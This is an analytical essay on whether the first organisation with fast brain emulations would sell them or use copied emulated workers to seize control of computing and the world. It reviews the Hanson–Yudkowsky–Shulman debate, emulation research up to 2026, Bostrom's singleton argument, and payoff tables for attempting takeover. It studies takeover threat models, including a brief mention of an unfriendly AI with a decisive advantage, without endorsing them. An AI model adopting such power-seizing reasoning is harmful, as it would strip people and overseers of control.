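# Would the first organisation with fast brain emulations use them to dominate computing or release them?

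## Fast emulations and the choice facing whoever has them first

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. In older texts, "upload", "em" and "bot" mean the same thing. No such program exists yet. If one did, its owner could copy it like any other software and, with enough hardware, run it much faster than a living person thinks. A *fast emulation* runs at some multiple of human speed.

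Those two properties raise the question of what the first organisation to have fast emulations would do with them. This *first holder* could be a firm, government or research group, and for a while it would presumably be the only one with the technology. It might sell or share the technology, as companies do with most inventions, or keep its emulations and use them to gain *computing dominance*, meaning control of so much of the world's computing power that no rival or coalition could match its emulated workforce. A group that gained such dominance might never lose it, so the choice matters for the long-run future and not only for one industry.

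### What an emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating one. An emulation matches the brain's outputs by running the same internal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail, whereas a simulation can match them by any means that work. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can copy the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

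Building a brain emulation would not require a theory of the mind. In the magazine Extropy (1994), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, compared the task to porting software. Programmers can port a program to a new machine without understanding the program, if they understand the language it is written in. In a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as cells and synapses, the junctions between cells. If researchers model each kind of unit well enough and record every unit's state and connections, the emulation should behave like the person.

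Emulating a brain takes a scan, models of brain cells, and computers. Scanning in enough detail destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice. Software then traces each neuron through the stack to produce a wiring diagram, or *connectome*. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

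A wiring diagram shows which cells connect but not how a cell responds to signals, so modellers also need equations. The simplest equations treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires past a threshold, while elaborate ones track the channels in its membrane. Modellers must set the parameters in either kind, ideally from recordings of living brains, but no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The models also need rules for how connections change with experience, because an emulation that could not learn would be of little use as a worker.

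*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that emulating a human brain would take about 20,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI. Even with that many, the chips would spend most of their time moving data.

### Copying and speed

Raising and training a surgeon takes decades, but a copy of an emulated surgeon would have the original's full skill as soon as it had a computer to run on. Hanson explored the consequences in Extropy using the example of a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If nobody stops her, she keeps making copies until contract lawyers' wages fall to her minimum, and by then a large share of all contract lawyers are her copies. A few people willing to do this are enough to transform a trade. The first organisation with emulations could therefore staff an entire organisation by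 copying one able recruit per profession, if it had enough hardware.

A faster emulation can do more work in the same calendar time. Its subjective time, the time it experiences, is calendar time multiplied by its speed.

| Calendar time | At 10 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years | 27 years |
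| 1 week | 10 weeks | 19 years | 192 years |
| 1 month | 10 months | 83 years | 830 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |

The first holder's *lead* is how far ahead of the next project it is in calendar time. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed throughout a six-month lead would gain 500 years of experience.

That figure can mislead, because the rest of the world does not speed up. Hanson noted that computers would seem slower and the Earth bigger to a fast upload. At 1,000 times human speed, a five-minute wait for a reply from an ordinary colleague lasts three and a half days for the emulation, and a factory that takes two years to build takes two thousand. So speed helps most with work that is mostly thinking, such as mathematics or programming, and least with work that has to wait for chemistry, construction or other people.

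Hanson suggested that uploads might go mad, or lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. At 10,000 times human speed, a thousand subjective years pass in about five weeks. An employer could restart from earlier saved copies, but whatever the uploads they replaced had learned would survive only in what those uploads had written down.

### Between seizing and releasing

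At one extreme, the first holder could publish the scan, the cell models and the software that runs them. This would spread the technology quickly, and nobody could take it back. Fly researchers already publish openly. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), dated 3 September, describes a map of 166,700 neurons that took 44 person-years to make and is open to anyone. Mineault (2026) reported in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that by 14 September members of the public had connected it to video games, a robot and cryptocurrency trading.

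The holder could instead license the software for customers to run on their own machines. It would then earn money from other people's hardware as well as its own, but it would have to give customers copies of the software. Hanson warned in 1994 that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves. Such a theft would also end the licensor's monopoly.

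Renting out the emulations' work avoids that exposure. The software stays on the holder's computers, while clients send in tasks and get back results. Hanson expected some families of copies to decide centrally how many copies to make, and to charge well above the cost of running one more copy to recover the cost of training. A first holder that rented out its emulations' work would have that kind of control from the start. It could also turn clients away, including anyone who wanted help building a rival emulation.

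The organisation could also use the emulations in-house to design drugs or chips, write software or trade shares, without selling emulated labour. Customers would buy the products, and outsiders might notice only that the company was unusually productive.

The remaining option is to use the emulations to gain control over others by acquiring computers, money, political influence or weapons until nobody can refuse the holder's demands. People usually have this option in mind when they ask whether the first holder would "seize" the future or "release" the technology.

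A company would probably consider more options than dominating computing or releasing the emulations. It could use them in-house without trying to dominate the industry. It could also let others use the technology by publishing, licensing or renting it, and these forms of release would leave it in very different positions. After publishing, it would have nothing left to withhold, whereas a firm that rented out the emulations' work would give away no secrets, could stop at any time, and would earn income to spend on more computers.

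The first holder could also combine these options. It might rent out emulations running at human speed and reserve those running at 1,000 times human speed for its own research. Or it might start by renting and seek control once it had bought enough hardware. A company seeking dominance and a company seeking profit could behave identically for the first few months, so evidence that the first holder would sell something does not settle much unless we also know what it would sell and what it would keep.

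### Where the question came from

Hanson's 1994 essay describes an open labour market, with lenders, wages and competing families of copies. The dispute over what the first holder of fast emulations would do developed in November 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were debating whether a generally intelligent AI would improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". In a post that *[SEQ RERUN] Emulations Go Foom* dates to 22 November, Hanson described the rapid-takeoff scenario he thought most likely, in which the takeoff came from emulations rather than from AI that programmers design from scratch.

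Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of advanced technology, replied in two guest posts, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" and "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", arguing that a takeover was possible. The economist James Miller added "Billion Dollar Bots". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the exchange. Yudkowsky worried mainly about designed AI and treated emulations as a side issue.

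In his 1994 scenario, Hanson explicitly supposed that designing intelligence from scratch would turn out to be one of the hardest tasks people face. Computers as powerful as a brain would then arrive before anyone could write a mind to run on them, and scanning brains would supply one instead.

### What researchers can emulate in 2026

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986. Two projects, OpenWorm and the more recent BAAIWorm, have since connected models of its nervous system to simulated bodies. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Schons calls the resulting behaviour limited and often inaccurate.

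Sceptics point out that researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years without producing a convincing digital worm. Schons blames how hard it is to record the worm's neurons. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own diameter every second, and no algorithm can follow it. The best recordings therefore capture about half of the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that moves freely. This is a reasonable explanation for the delay, but it also implies the sceptics' main point, that a wiring diagram is not enough.

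Work on emulating the fruit fly has come further. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome of a fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, into a running model. As Mineault describes it, every neuron got the same parameters, and a single constant, found by trial and error, scaled the strength of every connection. When the researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the feeding circuits in patterns that roughly matched recordings from real flies. This is impressive for such a crude model, but the team had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model did not fly or learn.

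In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a simulated body with 87 joints and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The virtual fly finds food, stops to groom off simulated dust, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that a small number of neurons steer separate walking controllers, which the developers had trained to imitate real flies, and that staff chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The visual signals are "decorative" for now, and learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

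Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington reported that it had attached a model of a *worm's* connectome to a virtual fly body, trained the link between them by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and got the body to walk. If a model of a worm's brain can drive a fly's body, a walking fly is very weak evidence that anyone has captured the fly's brain. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter, in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, that Eon's creation is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

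Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. The largest dense reconstruction is of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. Models cover only regions of the brain. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, cited a model with 230,000 neurons.

Scanning is getting cheaper very quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now considers five years and $100 million feasible, though elsewhere the same essay gives a figure in the low hundreds of millions. One reason for the drop is tracing software from Google that cuts the proofreading about eighty-fold. Recording neural activity has no comparable shortcut, and Schons writes in the *Guide* that whole-brain recording in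 mice may not arrive until late this century, if at all. A human emulation therefore depends on inferring what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

The closest thing to a human brain in software is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, which ran 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The researchers guessed at the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, which was far too coarse to show single cells. The simulation ran at 1/120 of human speed, so even this simplified network would have to run 120,000 times faster to reach 1,000 times human speed.

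Forecasts vary less than one might expect, perhaps because few people make them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Schons forecasts a good emulation of a fly or larval fish in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human in the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic, and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute also expects a human emulation in a few decades.

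Even the late-2040s date is only for generic human emulations, which Schons expects to come first. They would be assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories or personality. The debate requires emulations with skills, like Hanson's contract lawyer, who is valuable because she already knows contract law. A generic brain would not know it, so a first holder that wanted a skilled workforce would have to educate its emulations or wait for a further advance.

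Language models already surpass people at many cognitive tasks. Scott Alexander argued in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning has moved much faster than uploading, so Hanson's scenario, in which emulations come first, is now unlikely. If an organisation nevertheless obtained fast emulations of skilled people before anyone else, its rivals would already have capable AI, which could leave it with a much smaller advantage than the debaters of 2008 had in mind.

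## The case that the first holder would keep them and take over computing

In his 2008 scenario, Hanson supposed that a project would start selling emulations once running one cost much less than people with the same skills earn, because the revenue would be too large to pass up, even at some risk of leaks. Shulman replied in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" that the project could also stop hiring people at that point. It could cheaply copy the skill of improving emulations, which would give it a reason to keep its supply of that skill private.

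### From scarce experts to scarce computers

Until emulations are cheap, progress depends on human workers. Shulman imagined a billion-dollar project with thousands of scientists and engineers of widely varying ability, who learn much of what they know on the job. More money would not speed up such a project much, because few outsiders have the skills and newcomers need time to learn the design.

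Then the cost of running an emulated engineer falls below a living engineer's pay. If the emulation does not know some branch of neuroscience, it can study the subject at high speed, and the project can then copy the trained emulation. From that point, the project is limited by its supply of computers rather than experts.

Suppose, using invented prices, that an engineer costs $200,000 a year and a copy of the project's best engineer costs $50,000 a year in computing. A budget of $1 billion a year would pay for 5,000 engineers, if that many exist, or 20,000 copies of the best one. If the copies then found a way to run an emulation on a tenth of the hardware, the same budget would run 200,000 of them, while a rival that hired people would still get 5,000 engineers.

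Shulman reasoned that if a few thousand people of mixed ability had been making real progress, millions of copies of the most able should make much more, even with diminishing returns. Each gain in efficiency also enlarges the workforce looking for the next one. In his growth equation for this loop, the outcome depends heavily on how much hardware the project has, so the holder's best use of money is to buy more computers. Shulman thought a government could assign its project a large share of the nation's server farms, while a private firm could earn the money by selling games, music and books without telling customers who had made them.

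Shulman's comments under "Emulations Go Foom" describe two ways events might unfold next. In one, a company scans people who share an ideology, buys up much of the world's existing hardware across several countries, and uses its huge workforce to lobby governments and make deals with them. In the other, a state scans carefully chosen loyalists, puts some copies in charge of military robots and surveillance, and sets the rest to research until it can extend its control to the whole planet. Both scenarios depend on the copies staying loyal. Shulman later argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

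In "Total Tech Wars", posted a week later, Hanson conceded that one group could gain enormous wealth "to use as they saw fit" if it made the last key modelling breakthrough when computers were already cheap. But if scanning and modelling worked well before computers were cheap enough, emulated workers would displace people gradually as prices fell.

Schons's estimate of 20,000 graphics processors per human brain supports the gradual case, since an emulation that needed that many would cost far more than any engineer. Shulman's argument would apply only after costs had fallen a long way. Hanson expected the first several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without understanding how it works, and thought that anyone with that understanding could also make the emulated people smarter. If Yudkowsky is right,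 the holder would reach the point where Shulman's argument applies later than Hanson expected, but would be more formidable by then.

### Reasons not to sell

Hanson put the value of exclusive rights to a cheap emulation at many trillions of dollars, so a firm would need a good reason not to sell. The plainest commercial reason is that it could earn more by selling later. Shulman did not expect intellectual property law to protect the technology, so selling it would end the monopoly, and competition would drive down the returns. A firm that first spent time improving its emulations would have a far more valuable asset. He thought this alone would lead a firm that cared only about profit to wait.

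That argument is sound, but it falls well short of showing that the firm would take over computing. It gives the firm a reason to delay and to keep the software to itself. It doesn't give the firm a reason to refuse to rent out the emulations' work, since renting leaves the software on the firm's own machines. Even the information companies in Yudkowsky's supporting example sell services or products while keeping their source code private.

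A second reason not to release the emulations is that the profits might soon be worthless. Shulman expected release to create a new majority of emulated people, push wages below what a human being needs to live on and upset the military balance between states. Democracies would have to either deny emulations the vote or hand them political power. An executive who expected property rights to collapse soon afterwards would have little reason to sell. Shulman added that such an executive might also wonder whether they would survive.

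Hanson expected property to hold up better than this. In his book *The Age of Em*, some biological people live on income from investments in upload companies. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls this too optimistic, because much cleverer uploads should find a way to take that income, but it does not explain how. Shulman wrote that most genocides of the past hundred years involved the expropriation and murder of an unusually prosperous minority. That pattern is worrying, but looking only at genocides leaves out the prosperous minorities who kept their lives and property.

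An organisation could fear the effects of release and still have little reason to keep its emulations to itself. Hanson could not see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead of the next. If the next project is going to sell its emulations, withholding the first ones would preserve the old economy for only about a year. To preserve it for longer, the first holder would have to stop every other project.

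Shulman wrote that releasing the information would also give other states and groups the chance to attempt a takeover themselves. In "Billion Dollar Bots", James Miller expected governments to see this coming years ahead. He supposed that some rich group would build the first emulation for the prestige, on billions of dollars' worth of hardware rented at off-peak times. It might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one, and it would be useless as a worker, but everyone would know that computers get cheaper, and governments would spend trillions of dollars on projects of their own. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that everyone went slowly and carefully, yet each would do better by hurrying, whatever the other did.

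Hanson thought that people who expect a total war tend to bring one about, and that nobody needs to treat emulation as a race. But when Yudkowsky asked what he would do with unlimited power, Hanson described a dozen people standing around a ring that makes whoever grabs it first invincible. He said he would take the ring if no deal were possible, someone else were about to grab it, and he thought he would use it better. He considered the story unlikely and warned that its drama makes people overrate it. He and Shulman therefore disagreed much more about whether the first holder would be in that position than about what a reasonable person would do there.

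The motive need not be selfish either. Shulman could imagine social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians running such a project because they dreaded the competitive alternative. On Earth, that alternative might resemble Hanson's example of a contract lawyer who copies herself until wages fall to her minimum. In space, rival colonists might waste most of the available resources in the rush to claim them, which Hanson had called burning the cosmic commons. Yudkowsky thought a future with no central authority to prevent this was the "obviously abhorrent" one. Shulman thought a state with a lead and a loyal emulated population could disarm the world's dictatorships and solve problems of this kind.

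Shulman predicted this behaviour but did not recommend it. He preferred treaties backed by inspection to trusting the motives of whoever was ahead. He also very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. If he was right, the motives that matter are the government's.

### The dispute over opportunity cost

Hanson answered Shulman's post by calling it "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a firm that sells something for more than it costs to make gets richer, but being rich does not make it better at finding new ways to get rich. An advantage in making emulations therefore does not help the firm learn to make them more cheaply. It can invest in research, but so can everyone else with money.

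Yudkowsky objected that the researchers would themselves be emulations, so whoever had the cheapest emulations would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost.

The next day's comments clarified the point. The opportunity cost of using something is the value of its best other use. Suppose the emulated engineer costs $50,000 a year to run and clients would pay $200,000 a year for the same work. A holder that puts this engineer on its own research gives up the $200,000 that a rival would pay to rent one. On Hanson's reasoning, the research therefore costs both of them the same.

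Yudkowsky replied that the leader gets its emulations "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage compounds. Hanson answered that if buying from yourself at wholesale prices were such a big advantage, firms would form giant cooperatives to do it. In practice, conglomerates tend to suffer from clumsy internal pricing, and most work better after being broken up.

Shulman replied that Hanson had changed the scenario. Shulman's post was about the *first* project with cost-effective emulations, when nobody else had any. That project can turn cash into better emulations by renting hardware and running its own emulated researchers. A competitor with the same cash has to hire people, and gets a vastly lower return on its research spending. Shulman also thought it odd to say that wealth in the form of highly intelligent researchers, engineers and managers does not help its owner find more.

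James Miller then sided with Hanson on a narrower point, that a head start need not give a firm a financial advantage. Suppose firm A has a cost-effective design, and firm B would need a lot of time and capital to develop one. A can do more with each dollar, but B can still raise all the money it wants on the capital markets if investors expect it to make a long-term economic profit, meaning a profit after subtracting what its resources could have earned elsewhere.

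Shulman accepted this only where courts enforce contracts, property is secure, and a firm can approach lenders without prompting its government to seize the project. If a borrower used the money to take control of the world, its creditors could no longer collect through the courts and would have to trust it to repay them.

Hanson is right about how to count costs, but whether his argument answers Shulman's depends on how many firms supply emulated engineers. If several rent them out at the going rate, a rival can hire the same workers at the same price, and the leader is simply a rich company. Shulman assumed a sole supplier, which could refuse to deal with competitors. Rivals would then have to pay people to do the work, and some of it may need more experts than exist.

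Even a sole supplier that rents to everyone has some advantage over rivals that rent from it, for a reason neither side spelled out. Suppose it rents out 1,000 emulations at $200,000 each, for $200 million a year, and would have to cut the price to $190,000 for everyone to rent out another 100. Its revenue would rise to $209 million, so the extra 100 would bring in only $90,000 each. The holder therefore gives up only $90,000 for each one it keeps for its own research, while a rival pays $200,000 for each one it rents. In this case the holder does get Yudkowsky's "wholesale" price. The gap will be small while emulations are few and human wages set the price, and competition would close it.

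Miller's point also assumes that investors expect firm B to make money even though it will arrive second, in a market where the leader may already have cut its costs sharply. They might, since Hanson thought copycats would probably profit more than the pioneers. But funding cannot give B the design or make up the months it has lost. Shulman's reply also creates a problem for his own side. If a takeover puts an end to debts, lenders who understand what the leader is planning should refuse to lend to it, and it would have to raise its money quietly or from a government.

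So Shulman and Yudkowsky have the stronger argument, but only while, as Shulman assumes, one organisation alone knows a cost-effective design. That assumption is weaker than it was in 2008, because a rival that can put capable AI to work on the problem no longer depends entirely on hiring people.

### Would people use a decisive advantage?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what a project would do if it already had a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technology and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The project could use it to form a *singleton*, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton need not be a tyranny, and in his paper *What is a Singleton?* (2006) Bostrom allows for one whose inhabitants, or their elected representatives, decide what it does.

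Bostrom concludes that a power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would probably form a singleton. He is more doubtful that an ordinary human organisation would.

Most people value additional resources less the more they already have. They will not stake all they own on a coin toss that might double it, and a state will not risk its whole territory for a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much, although both bets break even on average. People also follow rules that do not maximise anything, such as stopping when they have enough, refusing to do certain things whatever the benefits, or behaving as they think someone in their position should. They are often unsure what seizing power would lead to, since even successful revolutions tend to disappoint the revolutionaries.

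Conspirators must also worry about each other. Bostrom imagines a group of a hundred in which sixty can take power and shut out the rest. Nothing then stops thirty-five of the sixty from shutting out the other twenty-five, and so on, so every member has some reason to defend the existing rules. Lastly, conquest brings heavy losses. The United States might have been able to dominate the world during its nuclear monopoly, but the war would have caused almost unthinkable losses. A far greater lead would reduce them. Bostrom gives the example of a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm through very effective propaganda.

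Bostrom's conclusion about superintelligence does not automatically apply to an organisation with emulations, which falls somewhere between a government and a superintelligent AI. Emulations are copies of people, so they would start with human scruples and attitudes to risk, as would their owners. Their speed would give them much longer to plan, but they could not find out any sooner how foreign governments would react. Copies of one trusted person might have less to fear from each other than Bostrom's hundred conspirators do, but the human owners would still have to worry about one another and about the copies.

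The first holder's lead might carry over if the emulations could build a superintelligence. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine studying the relevant work for a hundred years in eight hours, which requires running at about 110,000 times human speed, and then splitting into a million copies at a thousandfold speedup. In one month those copies would do about 80 million years of work, and Shulman doubted that they would fail to write an AI smarter than themselves. *Superintelligence 27*, which summarises a later chapter of Bostrom's book, raises a similar concern that emulations would lengthen the leader's lead and might let it develop AI with little disturbance from others.

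### What control would have to be worth

Whether the holder should try to take over computing depends heavily on what it wants. If selling is worth 10 to the holder, successful control 1,000 and a failed attempt −100, then an attempt with probability of success *p* is worth 1,000*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average. That is more than selling is worth whenever *p* is above 10 per cent, so a holder with these values should try even if it will probably fail.

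The 10 and the 1,000 come from Yudkowsky, who used them for an "unfriendly" AI (one indifferent to human welfare) that has just gained a decisive first-mover advantage. His example includes no loss from failure, because the AI succeeds if it tries. The 100 and all the other values below are assumptions.

If control is worth only 20 to the holder, twice as much as selling, trying to take control is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above about 92 per cent. In general, the threshold is the sum of the value of selling and the loss from failure, divided by the sum of the value of control and the loss from failure.

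| Value of control (selling is worth 10) | Chance of success needed if failure costs 100 | Chance needed if failure costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 100 | 55% | 92% |
| 20 | 92% | 99% |

The bottom row probably describes a human executive who wants houses, yachts and a foundation, since selling would already pay for all of those. This is Bostrom's point about diminishing returns, and I find no reason in the 2008 exchange to think ordinary greed would overcome it.

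Miller and Shulman gave reasons why some people might belong higher up. Miller described ten people on an island with limited food, each of whom would live longer if the others were gone, and then ten billion people in a universe with limited usable energy. If resources can buy extra years of life without limit, a rich person never runs out of uses for them. Shulman added that a secure ruling elite, such as the top ten thousand party members in North Korea, might well prefer a millionfold gain in their own future well-being to an even split with the rest of humanity. He thought a group that began with noble intentions could drift into the same position.

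People who want control for everyone's benefit may value it even more than greedy people do. Someone who wants luxuries can eventually have enough of them, but someone who believes that control will decide how trillions of future people live has no obvious point at which to stop seeking more. Such a person may also have stronger scruples about seizing power, which this argument doesn't take into account.

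A holder that fears the effects of release needs a lower chance of success to justify trying for control. Suppose it expects selling to wreck the economy and leave the holder itself worse off than before, at −50 instead of 10. Even if control is worth only 20, the chance of success it needs drops from 92 per cent to 42 per cent. A holder with modest ambitions could then have reason to try. It could also start by renting and decide in six months whether to try for control, when its chances might be better.

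## The case that the first holder would sell

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson expected emulation to develop slowly and expensively in a crowded field. By the time anyone's emulations could earn money, their owner would be a company with investors to repay and competitors close behind, so it would sell without ever weighing that choice against control of the world.

### From the first success to the first sale

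The scenario begins with investors estimating their odds of success. Hanson thought an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success might be worthwhile for society even if it cost a trillion dollars. But nobody would fund it, because the investors would keep only a small part of the benefit, and people who control that much money hear too many crazy plans from people who seem clever. He expected dozens of groups to try once a 1 per cent chance cost less than a billion dollars.

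Many long-shot attempts do not necessarily produce a close race. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, it takes 69 of them to give even odds that any succeed, and in about 70 per cent of the cases where any succeed, only one does. The close competition in Hanson's scenario therefore has to come mostly from imitation. Hanson expected imitators because news of a working emulation would attract enormous investment and he could not imagine many different ways to build one. That is why he put the lead at not much more than a year.

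The first success would be expensive. Hanson expected teams to aim for accuracy first, spending whatever they could afford, until one had a clearly sane and cooperative emulation that people could talk to. Most projects would run out of money before that, since few investors tolerate a decade of losses, and others would learn from their failures what to avoid.

The leading team would try to make its emulation cheaper by taking one shortcut after another, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. A few insights would bring large savings, but most of the progress would come from many small improvements. Different teams might therefore be the first to emulate a person, the first to sell emulations and the first to reach really low costs. Success would also depend on managing thousands of details and on getting along with suppliers, distributors and regulators.

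Hanson's example is the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart, who saw early that a team could use computer tools to build better computer tools. Engelbart also foresaw the broad features of later software, but could not turn these insights into success for his team. Hanson concluded that culture, competing standards, marketing and regulation had done more than early insight to decide who gained from computers. The example is a good reason to doubt that the cleverest team must win, but Engelbart could not make a thousand copies of his best programmer, as an organisation with emulations could.

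Hanson expected the first sales when an emulation cost substantially less than some profession's wages. A faster emulation can meet that threshold at a higher price because it does more work. If an engineer earns $200,000 a year, an emulation that runs ten times as fast and does the work of ten engineers is worth up to $2 million a year. Hanson thought such revenue would probably be irresistible. He thought a leading country might use it to dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but he did not see how it could dominate more than that without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

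He also expected sales to build slowly, because regulators would have to approve the product and customers would have to accept emulated colleagues and reorganise their work around them, which might take months or years. This is realistic, but it weakens his case. By his own account, the opportunity cost of using an emulation for in-house research is whatever a client would have paid for it. If there are few clients in the first year, that cost is low while the holder's lead is largest.

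### Dependence on the wider economy

Five days after the first exchange, Hanson reposted parts of his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky* (autarky means economic self-sufficiency). He argued that people who write about the future keep imagining small groups that need almost nothing from anyone else, perhaps because human minds evolved in tribes like that. People have since become rich by specialising and trading across the world, and he expected them to keep doing so.

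One of Hanson's examples is the "genie" factory, a refrigerator-sized machine that would build any product atom by atom. He estimated that manufacturing took about 15 per cent of the economy's output, of which about a third paid for equipment. Atomic precision alone would make only the equipment cheap. To eliminate the remaining manufacturing costs, someone would also have to automate quality control, waste handling and error recovery, and fit everything into one machine.

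Hanson made the same objection to the idea that one small group could suddenly outgrow the world. For that to happen, progress in the group's technology would have to depend only on advances that the group could keep producing by itself, and that technology alone would have to be enough to take over everything else. He wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology. Chip design, for example, keeps getting harder, and it advances because a richer world can spend more on it. He granted that self-sufficiency was physically possible, but doubted that people would find it worthwhile.

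Yudkowsky replied that automating one step of a process helps only a little while people still do the others, because the whole process has to run at human speed. Removing the last person lets the whole process speed up. He also pointed out that sending data costs almost nothing, yet a typical computer does its hard calculations on its own chips instead of sending them to distant specialists. Hanson answered that automated producers could still specialise and ship parts to one another.

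In *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that a fast AI would find it easier to copy itself into the jobs around it than to bring people up to speed. The reader added that interdependence does people no good if they are not part of it. Both points apply at least as well to emulations, since a project that can copy a lawyer, an accountant and a chip designer has much less need to hire people for those jobs.

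The first holder would still need chips, electricity and buildings. Suppose a new chip takes nine months to design and nine months to manufacture. Engineers running at 1,000 times human speed could in principle finish the design in under seven hours, but manufacturing would still take nine months, so the whole process would be only twice as fast. But if the computers already exist, a team of emulations can write more efficient software for running itself, test it and start using it without waiting for any supplier.

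The autarky argument is therefore strong if the first holder has to build its own hardware, but weak if for a while the holder needs only better software. Dominating computing would eventually require much more hardware than any young company owns. Chipmakers and data centre operators would have to keep supplying that hardware, and they could object.

### Fights that people start by expecting them

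In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson argued that people can frame any new technology as a war, because every important invention makes some people richer and leaves others behind, so people can always take sides. If one side decides that the other wants total victory, it will refuse to share or trade, suppress dissent at home and devote all its resources to winning. The other side then has good reason to do the same. Hanson's definition is that a total war exists, even without fighting, whenever a substantial group believes it does.

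He agreed that emulation was the largest disruption he could foresee, but he saw nothing else that linked it to war. He said that anyone who expected a fight over emulation but not over other big inventions had to explain the difference. He thought it far better for emulation firms to pursue profits and let themselves depend on one another, because each expected the others to do the same. He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races after overestimating the advantage of being first, but he gave no examples.

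Shulman had already suggested a reason for the difference. He expected states to be less peaceful if they had no material interest in peace, and to disarm all the others if they could do so safely. He compared letting a private firm develop emulations, when governments could exert more control, to letting private citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson replied that nuclear weapons are only good for war, whereas firms and countries would adopt emulations for the same reason they adopt any cheaper way of working.

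Yudkowsky objected to the word "war", since his concern was whether one group would end up with the option of taking over, whatever it then did. He distinguished three kinds of technological landscape:

| Landscape | If groups share advances | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody takes over | Nobody takes over |
| Steep | Nobody takes over | One group pulls ahead and dominates |
| Cliffs | One group may still get the option of taking over | One group gets the option of taking over |

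A prediction of war can be self-fulfilling only on the steep landscape, where sharing would keep everyone roughly level but distrust prevents it. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably like this and that AI had cliffs, but he didn't classify emulations. If emulations become useful gradually, as computers get cheaper, Hanson's warning is sound and important. If one discovery suddenly makes millions of them affordable, the discoverer will have the option to dominate computing, however peaceful everyone was beforehand.

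James Miller suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky were talking about different periods, with Hanson describing the years after the first emulations and Yudkowsky the time from about a day before an intelligence explosion onwards. This seems partly right, and a long gap between those periods would help reconcile their views, but Shulman's post is about how short that gap could be.

Hanson imagined a person who announces that he is going to squash an ant but has badly underestimated what the ant can do. Similarly, if taking over is hard, a project that announces a plan to do so will provoke serious conflict and gain nothing. A company that visibly refuses to sell a product worth trillions might provoke the same reaction without announcing anything. Selling would look less threatening, though Shulman expected governments to take over even a firm that was about to sell.

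### Self-interest as a restraint

Hanson expected self-interest to discourage the owners of emulations from "capricious devastation", as it has always discouraged the rich and powerful. Shulman answered that powerful people have ordinarily gained from leaving others alone, because they can trade with them or tax them. That incentive disappears once people's labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive and the materials that sustain them would be worth more in another use.

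Suppose a person needs $15,000 a year to live on. While an emulated worker costs $50,000, the person can work for less and still earn enough. If the cost falls to $5,000, no employer will pay the person more than that for the same work, and the $15,000 of resources the person uses would support three emulations. The person could still trade, but would not earn enough to live on, and somebody with no scruples could gain by taking the resources.

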